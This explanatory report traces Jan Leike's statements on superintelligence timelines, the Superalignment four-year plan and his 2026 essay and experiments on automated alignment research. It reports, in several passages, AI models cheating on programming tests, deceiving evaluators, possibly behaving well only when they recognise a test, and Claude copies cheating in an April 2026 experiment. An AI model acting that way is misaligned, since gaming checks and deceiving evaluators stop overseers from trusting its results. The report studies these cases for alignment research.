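# Jan Leike on when superintelligence might arrive

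## The 2023 statement that superintelligence could arrive this decade

Jan Leike is a German researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then did a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. After about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined the London laboratory DeepMind, as he told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He moved to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in early 2021, according to Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He became head of alignment there and, in July 2023, co-leader of its new Superalignment team. He joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in May 2024, according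 to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, and now leads its Alignment Science team.

In the post announcing the Superalignment team, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. This is Leike's best-known remark on timing. A forecast of when a technology will arrive is different from a research deadline or a judgement of how close current systems are, though readers often confuse the three. For example, a team can set itself a four-year deadline to solve a problem whether the technology is five or fifty years away.

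### The terms

Superintelligence here means an AI system vastly smarter than humans, which could also run faster than people and in many cooperating copies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less advanced: AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. In its newsletter on the OpenAI announcement, the Center for AI Safety described AGI in terms of the breadth of its abilities and gave humans as the familiar example of a general intelligence.

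A timeline is a view of when AI will reach a given level, such as AGI or superintelligence. The gap between those two dates depends on how quickly AI improves from one to the other. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months instead of years. One way this might happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then continue the research.

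Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, including when they cannot check its work. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike had helped develop. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system then learns to behave in ways the second model predicts they will prefer. The method relies on people being able to tell good work from bad. OpenAI used the name Superalignment for the problem of aligning systems too capable for people to judge their work, and for the team that Leike and Sutskever led until May 2024.

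The team's first aim was an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as human experts at alignment research. OpenAI would run it on large amounts of computing power and use its work to align stronger systems. Leike had proposed a similar approach in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which argued for building a system that could help find better alignment techniques rather than trying to solve the whole problem at once.

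### The sentence and its footnote

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, addresses timing in one sentence: "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade." If the decade ends with 2029, this meant within about six and a half years.

The opening clause is about the systems of mid-2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. Leike and Sutskever granted that superintelligence looked far beyond those systems, but they did not conclude that it must be many years away, since a large gap can close quickly if progress is fast enough.

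They wrote that superintelligence "could" arrive this decade, but gave no probability and no median date (the year by which they thought arrival as likely as not). Someone who put the chance at 10% could have signed the sentence, and so could someone who put it at 70%. The hedge looks deliberate, because elsewhere in the post they wrote without hedging that superintelligence "will be the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented" and that existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

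This makes the statement hard to refute. If the decade ends without superintelligence, that by itself will not make the statement wrong, just as a dry day does not make a forecaster wrong for saying it could rain. A critic would have to show that in July 2023 the chance was too small to be worth mentioning. If superintelligence does arrive early, the statement would also deserve less credit than a prediction that named a year.

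OpenAI backed the post by promising 20% of the computing power it had secured to that point, spread over four years, and the team aimed to solve the core technical problems in the same period. A commitment of that size suggests that the people behind it took the possibility seriously, but it is poor evidence of the odds they had in mind. The authors named human extinction as a possible result of superintelligence, and even a modest chance of that could justify a large commitment.

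A footnote to the word "superintelligence" explains that the term was chosen over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". It acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty over the speed of development" in the next few years and gives this as the reason for choosing "the more difficult target". Methods good enough for a superintelligence would presumably also work on weaker systems if progress turned out to be slow, but methods designed for weaker systems might fail if it turned out to be fast.

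The focus on superintelligence is weak evidence that the authors expected it soon, because they chose a demanding research target partly out of uncertainty about how fast the technology would move. The sentence in the main text still makes a strong claim, since superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. If superintelligence could arrive this decade, AGI could arrive at least as early.

### Whose view it was

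The post's "we" does not always refer to the same people. In "the compute we've secured" it can only mean the company, but in "we believe it could arrive this decade" it might mean the two authors, their team or OpenAI as a whole. The byline names Leike and then Sutskever, and credits team member Leopold Aschenbrenner and unnamed colleagues as contributors. The post appeared on the company's website and also served as a recruitment notice. It does not distinguish Leike's view from Sutskever's, or either man's private estimate from what OpenAI was willing to publish.

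Leike put his name to the post, so it is fair to hold him to its claims that superintelligence within the decade was a real possibility and that the speed of progress was very uncertain. It would be unfair to attribute a probability or an expected year to him. Writing that "Leike predicted superintelligence by 2030" misrepresents a joint statement about a possibility as his personal prediction.

Leike alone wrote one reply from that week, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment. Yudkowsky had asked him on Twitter how he would know if the team was failing or moving too slowly. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's reply that the team would watch the data as it came in, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and "monitor closely how quickly the tech develops". This fits the footnote,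 since in the reply he treated the pace of AI as something to measure along the way and did not forecast it.

### What Leike had said about timing before

In long interviews in 2018 and 2019, Leike discussed the direction of AI progress but didn't name a year for AGI or superintelligence. He told Wiblin and Harris in March 2018 that AI had been in "a period of rapid improvement" and that he expected this to continue. Although his next sentence began with "if", he also spoke of "when we actually do build AGI", so he seems to have thought it would arrive eventually.

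The fullest of these early accounts is the Future of Life Institute's interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (December 2019). Leike recalled choosing theory for his doctorate because it was unclear at the time what AGI would look like or how anyone would build it. He changed his mind because of DeepMind's results with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. He cited the company's Atari-playing system and AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, as evidence that the method "was going somewhere".

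The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how likely deep reinforcement learning was to scale up to AGI. Leike answered that he did not think anyone really knew, and that safety researchers should take the possibility "very seriously" and plan for it. In both the interview and the 2023 post, he declined to estimate the odds and argued that the possibility alone was reason enough to prepare.

In the 2019 interview, Leike came closer to giving a timeline when he discussed recursive reward modelling, which he was then working on. In this scheme, people train helper systems to assist them in judging the work of a more capable system. For a computer chip too complex for any person to assess, one helper might report on its speed and another on its heat. Perry asked when the scheme might become feasible, and Leike said it would be when researchers began to run out of tasks that people could judge directly.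 He expected human experts to decide how to split up each evaluation until tasks became so hard that an AI system would have to propose the split. He called that later stage "very, very far future stuff" and did not expect to work on it soon.

Three years later he was more ambitious about what AI could contribute. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the opening of an essay he published on 5 December 2022. He was optimistic partly because he believed language models "will be smart enough" for researchers to get useful alignment work from them. He also wrote that a few years earlier, the path to AGI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games, and that the technology had since developed in a way more favourable to alignment. This change in the expected route between the two statements is a reason to be cautious about any date he might have given in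 2019.

In the 2022 sentence, Leike was confident about models able to help with alignment research, writing "will" but giving no year. In July 2023, he and Sutskever were more guarded about superintelligence, a far higher bar, writing that it "could" arrive this decade.

In a February 2023 talk, five months before the OpenAI post, Leike suggested that some alignment problems might have no solution simple enough for humans to find, or to find "in the given time that we have" (Leike, 2023, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). This was part of his case for training AI to do alignment research, but he did not say how much time he thought there was. In 2019, he had put AI-proposed evaluations in the very far future. Proposing evaluations and doing alignment research are different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that he had come to expect useful AI research help much sooner.

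### How the press reported the sentence

Most of the coverage in July 2023 kept the word "could" but changed other parts of the statement. SiliconANGLE (2023) stayed closest to the original, reporting the two researchers' view that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. AIwire kept the timeframe but made arrival sound expected, writing that OpenAI was "anticipating" superintelligence, "possibly within this decade".

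Capelouto (2023), in *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’* on the news site Semafor, called the statement a "prediction" that AI could become smarter than humans "within the next decade". Read literally, this wording moves the limit from the end of the 2020s to the middle of 2033. It also describes a less capable system, since AI can be smarter than humans without being vastly smarter. DailyAI's *OpenAI plans to increase research efforts on “superintelligent” AI* (2023) put the date too early, stating that OpenAI believed superintelligence could come "within a few years".

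The small newsletter AI Authority wrote that OpenAI "believes this reality is coming in the next decade", which amounts to changing "could" to "will". It was the only one of these five reports to drop the hedge. The more common change was to attribute the view to OpenAI without mentioning the statement's two authors.

A video from the same month, *Time Until Superintelligence*, mixed up different kinds of claim. The narrator quoted the sentence accurately and pointed out that the wording was "this decade", not "in a decade". But he then treated the team's four-year research goal as a timeline, wondered what Sutskever thought was coming within four years, and compared the figure with estimates from other people in the field. One of these came from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, who had said that slowing AI development would probably become the right course at some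 point over the next decade or two. Suleyman was talking about when to slow down, and the OpenAI team's four years were its target for finishing a piece of research, so neither figure was an estimate of when superintelligence would arrive.

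## The four-year deadline and what Leike said it meant

Leike explained the deadline at length in two podcast interviews. Filan, who hosts the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), published his on 27 July 2023, and Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published his on 7 August. Wiblin mentioned that Leike had already spoken to AXRP. He also described OpenAI's announcement as two weeks old, so he probably recorded his interview around 19 July. Leike probably gave the two interviews close together, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain any differences between his answers.

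### Why four years

One of Wiblin's listeners asked why the target was four years, and whether that was roughly when Leike expected AGI. Leike didn't say yes or no, and he offered no other year. He said he was very uncertain and that nobody really knew, but that "a lot of us", presumably his colleagues, expected that AI systems could become much more capable over the next few years. He wanted to solve the problem before anyone needed the solution, ideally far in advance. He called four years "kind of a middle ground" because the team did not know how much time it had and wanted an ambitious deadline that it could still meet.

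He gave Filan much the same reasons. The deadline had to be late enough for the team to have a realistic chance of success, but early enough for the results to be useful if AI advanced very fast.

Leike had put it more briefly in a Twitter thread on the day of the announcement, which *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (Mowshowitz, 2023) reproduced: "I'd rather have alignment be solved too soon." If the team finished early, its methods would go unused until someone needed them, but if it finished late, people might face a superintelligence they had no way to control.

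Mowshowitz, a blogger, was sceptical of the plan but liked the ambitious deadline. Even if the work took six years, he wrote, the deadline might have saved a year. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to having a deadline at all. He argued that nobody "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable through continuous refinement. Leike's plan did involve refinement, with each AI system helping to align a slightly stronger one. But LeCun's objection still applies, because a deadline requires someone to decide when that process has gone far enough to count as a solution.

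### The schedule

Filan asked where the team should be after two years if it was on track. Leike worked backwards from the end date:

- **Mid-2027:** the team has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence.
- **Mid-2026:** it has mostly finished the automated alignment researcher, "assuming the capabilities are there".
- **Mid-2025:** it has a good idea of which techniques would align that system well enough for people to trust it with a lot of work. Nearly everything left to do is engineering.

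This allowed about two years for the open research questions, a year to build the automated alignment researcher and a year to use it.

The last year looks the hardest. Leike told Filan that he did not know what a solution for superintelligence would look like, and did not think anyone else did. He hoped it might include formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. He expected the first automated alignment researcher to work out how to align a better version of itself, which would then do the same for its successor, rather than tackle superintelligence directly. Fitting several rounds of this into a year would require research to move far faster than it does with people alone.

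The schedule also depended on work Leike's team was not doing. He told Wiblin that models capable of machine learning research would arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, and that his team's job was to make such models trustworthy. The models available in 2023 were not yet good enough. The team had tried training GPT-4 on alignment data and asking it for help with research, but it "just wasn't that useful". Leike said GPT-5 might not be useful enough either, in which case the team would turn to GPT-6.

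Leike told Filan that the dates depended on the pace of AI progress. If progress slowed, there might be no model able to do the research by 2027. The project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, superintelligence might arrive in less than four years, and the team would have to change its plan. He didn't say what the new plan would be, although this was the more dangerous case.

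### How fast AI might improve

Filan asked whether multiplying the alignment team with AI would feed into recursive self-improvement. Leike said it would have to. He thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely" and that people should prepare for one. Asked how fast, he said he didn't know, but he compared it to AlphaGo and the AI systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft, which had improved a great deal from week to week.

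Those systems went from mediocre to expert play very quickly, but they are weak evidence about how quickly an AI system could improve at research. Leike told Wiblin that games are easy to judge because they have a clear winner. Alignment research has no such measure of success, and he told Filan that experts disagreed about which directions were even promising.

Leike also told Filan that a model good at alignment research could probably find ways to train AI more efficiently, which developers could use to build a much stronger model. He gave two reasons to expect some delay before they did. Large pre-training runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, usually took a few months, and researchers could keep using their existing model during that time. It was also unclear how many easy efficiency gains remained.

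These delays would make a takeoff within weeks unlikely but still allow one within months. Going from human level to far beyond it would take a year if it required three training runs of four months each.

Leike had discussed efficiency in his December 2022 essay on alignment, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The computing power used in AI had been doubling about every 3.4 months and efficiency only every 16 months, so computing power grew about 26-fold in the time it took efficiency to double. If that pattern continued, AI researchers who could improve algorithms but not produce more chips would speed up only the smaller source of progress. Leike gave this argument little weight, because the trend might end or someone might discover a much better type of model.

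Leike's view of takeoff helps explain the early deadline, though it does not imply a date, because a fast takeoff would leave little time to prepare. He told Wiblin that he wanted to be "agnostic to the speed of tech progress", and that the best way to do this was to get as much done as possible beforehand. If a takeoff did come, automated alignment research was the best plan he knew of, because humans would be too slow to keep up with the machines.

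### The arithmetic of automation

Leike told Filan that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the team's tasks, because the team would then produce 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research. The multiple of 10 corresponds to AI doing 90% of the tasks, a percentage he didn't mention.

Suppose a piece of research takes one hour of human work, and AI takes over a share *a* of it. People now need to spend only 1 − *a* hours on each piece, so the same team can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. Automating 90% of the work gives 10 times the output, 99% gives 100 times, and 99.9% gives 1,000 times. The last few tasks matter a lot because going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies output by 10, as much as going from nothing to 90%.

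The calculation assumes that the share *a* measures human time, since automating 99 quick tasks and leaving one slow one would save much less than 99% of it. It also assumes that the AI does the work as well as people did, and that there is enough computing power for human time to be the only limit. Finally, it assumes that people can spend all the time they save on the remaining tasks, and that the automated work needs no human time, even for checking.

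The last assumption is especially doubtful, because the team's central worry was that an AI system might produce research that looked good but was not. Suppose that checking an automated task takes people 5% of the time they once spent doing it. Output then rises by 1/(1 − *a* + 0.05*a*):

| Share automated | Output with no checking | Output with 5% checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
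| 99% | 100 times | 16.8 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 19.6 times |

With that much checking, output can never exceed 20 times its original level, however much of the work AI does. Wiblin raised a similar concern, asking whether people might lose touch with what was happening if each had a million AI workers. Leike replied that this was the problem the team was trying to solve. He hoped AI could help with the checking and argued that judging research is easier than producing it.

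Some kinds of research probably take less effort to check than others. In his later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can test through experiments or formal methods. He suggests automating much of that work first and using the results to help automate the rest safely.

Leike told Filan that to keep up with a fast takeoff, automated researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". His team had about 20 people, and he thought it was unlikely to grow past 100 during the four years. If AI did 99.9% of the work, a team of 100 could complete about 1,900 years of work a week, and a team of 20 about 385. For 20 people to reach 2,000 years a week, AI would have to do about 99.98% of the work. His figure is therefore possible only if AI does almost everything and people spend almost no time checking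 it.

The same technology would also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike argued to Filan that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This depends on what "equally" means. If there were 20 alignment researchers and 200 people working on capabilities, adding 1,000 AI researchers to each group would bring them to 1,020 and 1,200, and alignment would almost catch up. If automation instead multiplied each group's output by 100, alignment would still be a tenth the size. Leike's own arithmetic multiplied output, so it does not support his claim that alignment would catch up.

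### Whether the deadline was a forecast

Some people read the four-year goal as a prediction that AGI would arrive by 2027. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". Mowshowitz, who quoted him, was unsure how unfair the summary was, since he thought a human-level alignment researcher would itself be an AGI. If he was right, Leike's schedule required AGI, or something close to it, by about mid-2026.

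Leike's other remarks suggest that he took early dates seriously. He told Filan that superintelligence might arrive within the four years. He told Wiblin that automated machine learning research would "happen soon enough", and he advised anyone considering a PhD to start working on alignment immediately because, he said, "I don't know if you'll have that much time".

Leike said what his team should have done by mid-2026 if the necessary AI existed by then, but he did not predict that it would. When Wiblin put the listener's question about AGI to him, he declined to give a date. He also wanted to stay agnostic about when AI would automate research. The closest he came to a forecast was to call such automation in the next few years "very possible, but also, it might not happen".

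The purpose of the deadline is another reason not to read it as a forecast. Leike wanted a solution before superintelligence arrived, so if he had firmly expected superintelligence in mid-2027, he would have needed to finish sooner. At the end of the interview, Wiblin joked that they had a much weirder world to look forward to "in the 2030s or 2040s". Leike did not dispute the dates, and said only that he didn't know exactly how things would go but that it would be weird. This is weak evidence because it was a friendly goodbye, but he could easily have objected if he had been confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2027.

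The case against reading the deadline as a forecast is stronger. The deadline shows that Leike thought an early arrival of superintelligence was likely enough to plan for, but it doesn't show that he thought it more likely than not.

Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chance of success at 15%. Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, which "could be a much harder question". His own estimate, which was not about timing, was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier.

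### What Leike promised if the team failed

Under the definition in OpenAI's announcement, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved it. Leike told Wiblin this was because it is very easy to convince yourself that you have done a good job on something you care about.

The announcement did not say that OpenAI would stop building more capable AI if the team failed. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whom Mowshowitz quoted, demanded a binding commitment to abandon that work if there was no solution within four years. Leike made no such commitment in either interview. He told Wiblin that OpenAI's non-profit board had the final say over releasing a model. He said that if AI became very powerful before researchers could align it, he would want the leading companies to meet, put more resources into alignment and slow down their other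 work, but he admitted he didn't know what would happen.

He was especially worried about a less clear-cut failure. He described to Filan a model that was probably safe, although a few experts still had doubts, and that could earn a billion dollars a week. The company might delay its release for a week, and then another, while tests remained inconclusive and commercial pressure grew. Better measures of alignment would help avoid this, because people would have less reason to disagree about the model's safety.

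Filan also asked what would happen if AI advanced as expected but the team's alignment methods were not ready after four years. "Well, we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable for it. After that, it might look for ways to gain more time or change its approach. He told Wiblin that the team would also need to publish what it had tried and the results, so that other people could judge its progress.

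## What Leike has said since leaving OpenAI

### The resignation thread and the end of the team

Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. On 17 May he gave his reasons in a thread on X that drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). He had joined the company because he thought it would be the best place to do AI research, as 10News' *Former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'* (2024) reported, but had come to disagree with its leaders about its priorities.

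Leike wrote that "building smarter-than-human machines is an inherently dangerous endeavor," as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. He thought people were long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously, and he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had at times struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

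Leike gave no date for AGI or superintelligence. The closest he came was "the next generations of models", which could mean anything from one year to several. His frustration at the lost months suggests that he still took an early arrival seriously. But OpenAI had publicly promised computing power for this work, so he might have complained just as much if he had expected superintelligence in 2045.

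Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, ten months into its planned four years. The first milestone Leike had given Filan, for mid-2025, was still a year away. A commentary in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is possible, but both of the team's leaders had just resigned, so the company would have had to reorganise the work whatever it thought of the risk.

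OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Leike and said the company was committed to doing more. TIME's profile *Jan Leike* (Booth, 2024) reported that in August 2024 Altman promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". This differs from the 2023 pledge in two ways. The 2023 pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would amount to only a tenth of the company's total if that total later doubled. It was also solely for aligning superintelligence, whereas a content filter for an ordinary chatbot could count towards the 2024 promise.

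Altman did not mention the four-year goal in either of his replies, as TIME reported them. Leike had told Filan that if the methods were not ready in time, the team would have to tell the public. The deadline would have been July 2027, but the team that made the promise no longer exists. Neither Leike nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether anyone still held to the goal.

Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of May. His team there studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, which was also the first aim of the Superalignment plan.

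That September, he told TIME he thought the field had made good progress over the past year, especially on scalable oversight, which helps people judge AI work too complex for them to judge alone. He expected smaller, trusted models to do more and more of the work of aligning larger ones. "You always feel like you're in a race against time," he said, but he was optimistic about solving the problem. He said "always", so he was describing how the job feels, which gives little indication of how long he thought the race would last. Booth also refers in the profile to "an impending transformation driven by superintelligent AI systems", but this is Booth's summary of Leike's view, not a quote from him.

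### The essay of January 2026

Leike's fullest later statement is *Alignment is not solved*, which he published on his blog on 22 January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been less hopeful at the start of 2025, when AI companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic, but in the 2026 post he said the memo "didn't age well".

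Leike changed his mind largely because of automated auditing, in which one AI model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model grades the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike called the measure very imperfect, partly because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. His best guess was that this explained only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, and he said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

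The essay's claim most relevant to when superintelligence might arrive is that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models "aren't really superhuman yet". People can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, Leike wrote, improving a model's alignment will be like trying to raise its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved.

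His answer was still to build an automated alignment researcher and leave the problem to it. He had given Wiblin the same answer in *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), where he called aligning the next generation of models a "substantially easier problem". He also said there that aligning superintelligence might be beyond any human now alive. He took less account of this possibility in the 2026 essay, where he argued that a human-level automated researcher can find the solution if humans can. If the problem is beyond humans, that argument doesn't help, and the plan would depend on the AI's speed and numbers, or on each generation of AI being able to improve the next.

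### How close "in sight" is

Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight" and that Claude's capabilities were "getting pretty close" to the level required. His evidence came from his own team's work in 2025:

- Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, most of which people had written by hand at the start of the year.
- It could run standard jobs, such as evaluations and simple training runs, mostly by itself.
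- It was doing the automated audits and most of the reading of transcripts.
- Every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 had passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team uses to assess research ideas.

The interview is the weakest of these. Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, and Leike names it in the same essay as a model prone to cheating on programming tests. If a model could pass the interview and still be far from doing the job, the interview measures only a small part of what a researcher does.

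A footnote gives a rough measure of the tools' value. In an informal poll around the time Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A manager who would give up five of 20 people must value 15 people with the tools at least as much as 20 without them, which implies that the tools make each person about a third more productive. At 10%, the gain is about 11%.

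Those gains amount to saving 10–25% of human time, whereas in 2023 Leike hoped for a hundredfold increase, which would save at least 99%. The poll was informal, and managers may have been reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Still, it suggests that writing code had been a smaller part of the job than "almost all research code" might imply, or that checking Claude's code took up much of the time saved.

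Leike acknowledged that some of the work was proving hard to automate. His team had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer and are difficult to judge, and had made little progress. One of these tasks is research taste, or choosing which research ideas to pursue. He suggested training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas and keeping the best results. He added that researchers spent only a very small fraction of their time on decisions about taste.

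That last point helps at first but matters less as automation advances. If taste takes 5% of researchers' time, it limits the gain to 20-fold, just as checking would if it took 5%.

### Recursive self-improvement and the time left

Near the end of the essay, Leike wrote that "the recursive self-improvement process has begun". He was more tentative about the consequences. He thought AI progress might now speed up a great deal, which could leave researchers little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

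The process could begin without leading to a fast takeoff. When AI does a small share of the research, it speeds up progress only slightly, and other limits such as computing power may hold progress back. Leike did not say how fast the process was moving.

Earlier in the essay he described the path to an automated researcher as a series of small improvements that looked "pretty continuous", which would let people develop safeguards alongside the models. This is consistent with the warning about time, because continuous progress can still be fast. The small steps would help only if each one lasted long enough for people to test the safeguards before the next.

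A reader commenting under the essay raised a different objection to the plan. The reader argued that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Those mistakes would also be hard to isolate, because even routine coding involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot and which to flag as interesting.

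Leike's partial answer, in his essay, is to have models replicate the most interesting results many times. This works well against random errors. If each check has a 10% chance of missing a mistake, three independent checks will all miss it one time in 1,000. But if the three checkers share the same blind spot, they will all miss it 10% of the time, and adding more checkers won't help. Leike also expected people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it would be in their own field. This is a better answer, but it requires human time, which the plan was supposed to save.

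### The experiment of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 Leike announced on X that Claude had made "fully autonomous progress" on scalable oversight, "significantly outperforming human researchers" at a cost of $18,000 (Leike, 2026). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment. The task was to find ways for a weak model to teach a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

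(taught strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher got 60% of questions right, the strong model could reach 80% at its best, and the taught model reached 75%, the score would be 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, scored 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $22 an hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, so Claude's advantage came partly from doing far more work.

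The success didn't carry over fully to other settings. Claude's best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model give that answer without using the teacher.

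"Fully autonomous" fairly describes how Claude chose and tested ideas, but people picked the problem, built the scoring system, suggested where each copy should start and disqualified results obtained by cheating. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score, and warned that the result did not mean current models were general-purpose alignment scientists. The experiment therefore supports the part of Leike's January argument about research with measurable results, but it did not test research taste. Later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, using Claude Opus 4.8, also focused on problems where an objective benchmark could show whether a fix had worked.

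### The calls for a slowdown

Leike signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026 and that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

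The request fits Leike's wish in 2023 for the leading companies to slow down together if alignment fell behind. The letter addressed the lack of a reliable way for competing companies to do this.

Some signatories added their own estimates of timing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list and its comments from the day of publication, includes a comment from a Meta engineer who thought superhuman AI likely within 3 to 10 years. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies over whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Leike signed the letter but left no comment, so his support for it shouldn't be read as agreement with these estimates.

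The debate grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, as *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's reply sounds much gloomier than Leike's January essay, but the two are compatible, because Leike had also called the problem unsolved and his plan was to build an AI that could work out the solution.

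### From dates to stages

The July 2023 statement said that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". Since leaving OpenAI, Leike has continued to assess the current state of AI, describing models as not yet superhuman, an automated researcher as in sight and recursive self-improvement as under way. The posts, essays and interviews consulted for the period from May 2024 to December 2026 contain no new date for AGI or superintelligence, though he may have given one elsewhere.

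The change is partly in emphasis, since even in 2023 his schedule depended on what AI could do by then. He may also have had no need to give an end date on his own blog, as a company does when it announces a four-year project. By 2026 he could also point to a system that was already doing part of the job. Any of these could explain the change even if his private estimate stayed the same.

Readers can check a claim about stages sooner than a forecast because it describes existing systems, but they can't use it to work out how long the next stage will take. An automated alignment researcher could be "in sight" for six months or for five years. The 2023 schedule called for it to be mostly finished by mid-2026, about five months after Leike wrote the essay, but he did not mention that schedule or offer a new one.

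## How the statements compare with events up to December 2026

In 2023, Leike planned to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, provided AI was capable enough by then. OpenAI dissolved the team that was going to build it, but Leike's team at Anthropic has the same aim. In 2026, several organisations measured how much AI research the best models could do.

### How much research AI was doing in 2026

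Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models produced the ratings, and people supervised the work.

In 2023 Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of his team's tasks, and he hoped this would increase the team's research a hundredfold. His arithmetic works only if those tasks take no human time. The 26% instead measures work that Claude leads under supervision, which does take human time, much as a PhD student can lead a project and still need several hours a week from a supervisor. It also leaves out any time Claude saves by helping on projects that people lead. If the work Claude led took no human time and it gave no help with the rest, the same staff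 could produce about 35% more research.

The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work. Epoch AI, a research group, lists more than sixty AI research tasks, and someone could weight them equally or by the hours each takes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a poll that March of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It would still be far above the 11–33% implied by the informal poll of managers in Leike's January essay, although the two polls asked different questions about different models.

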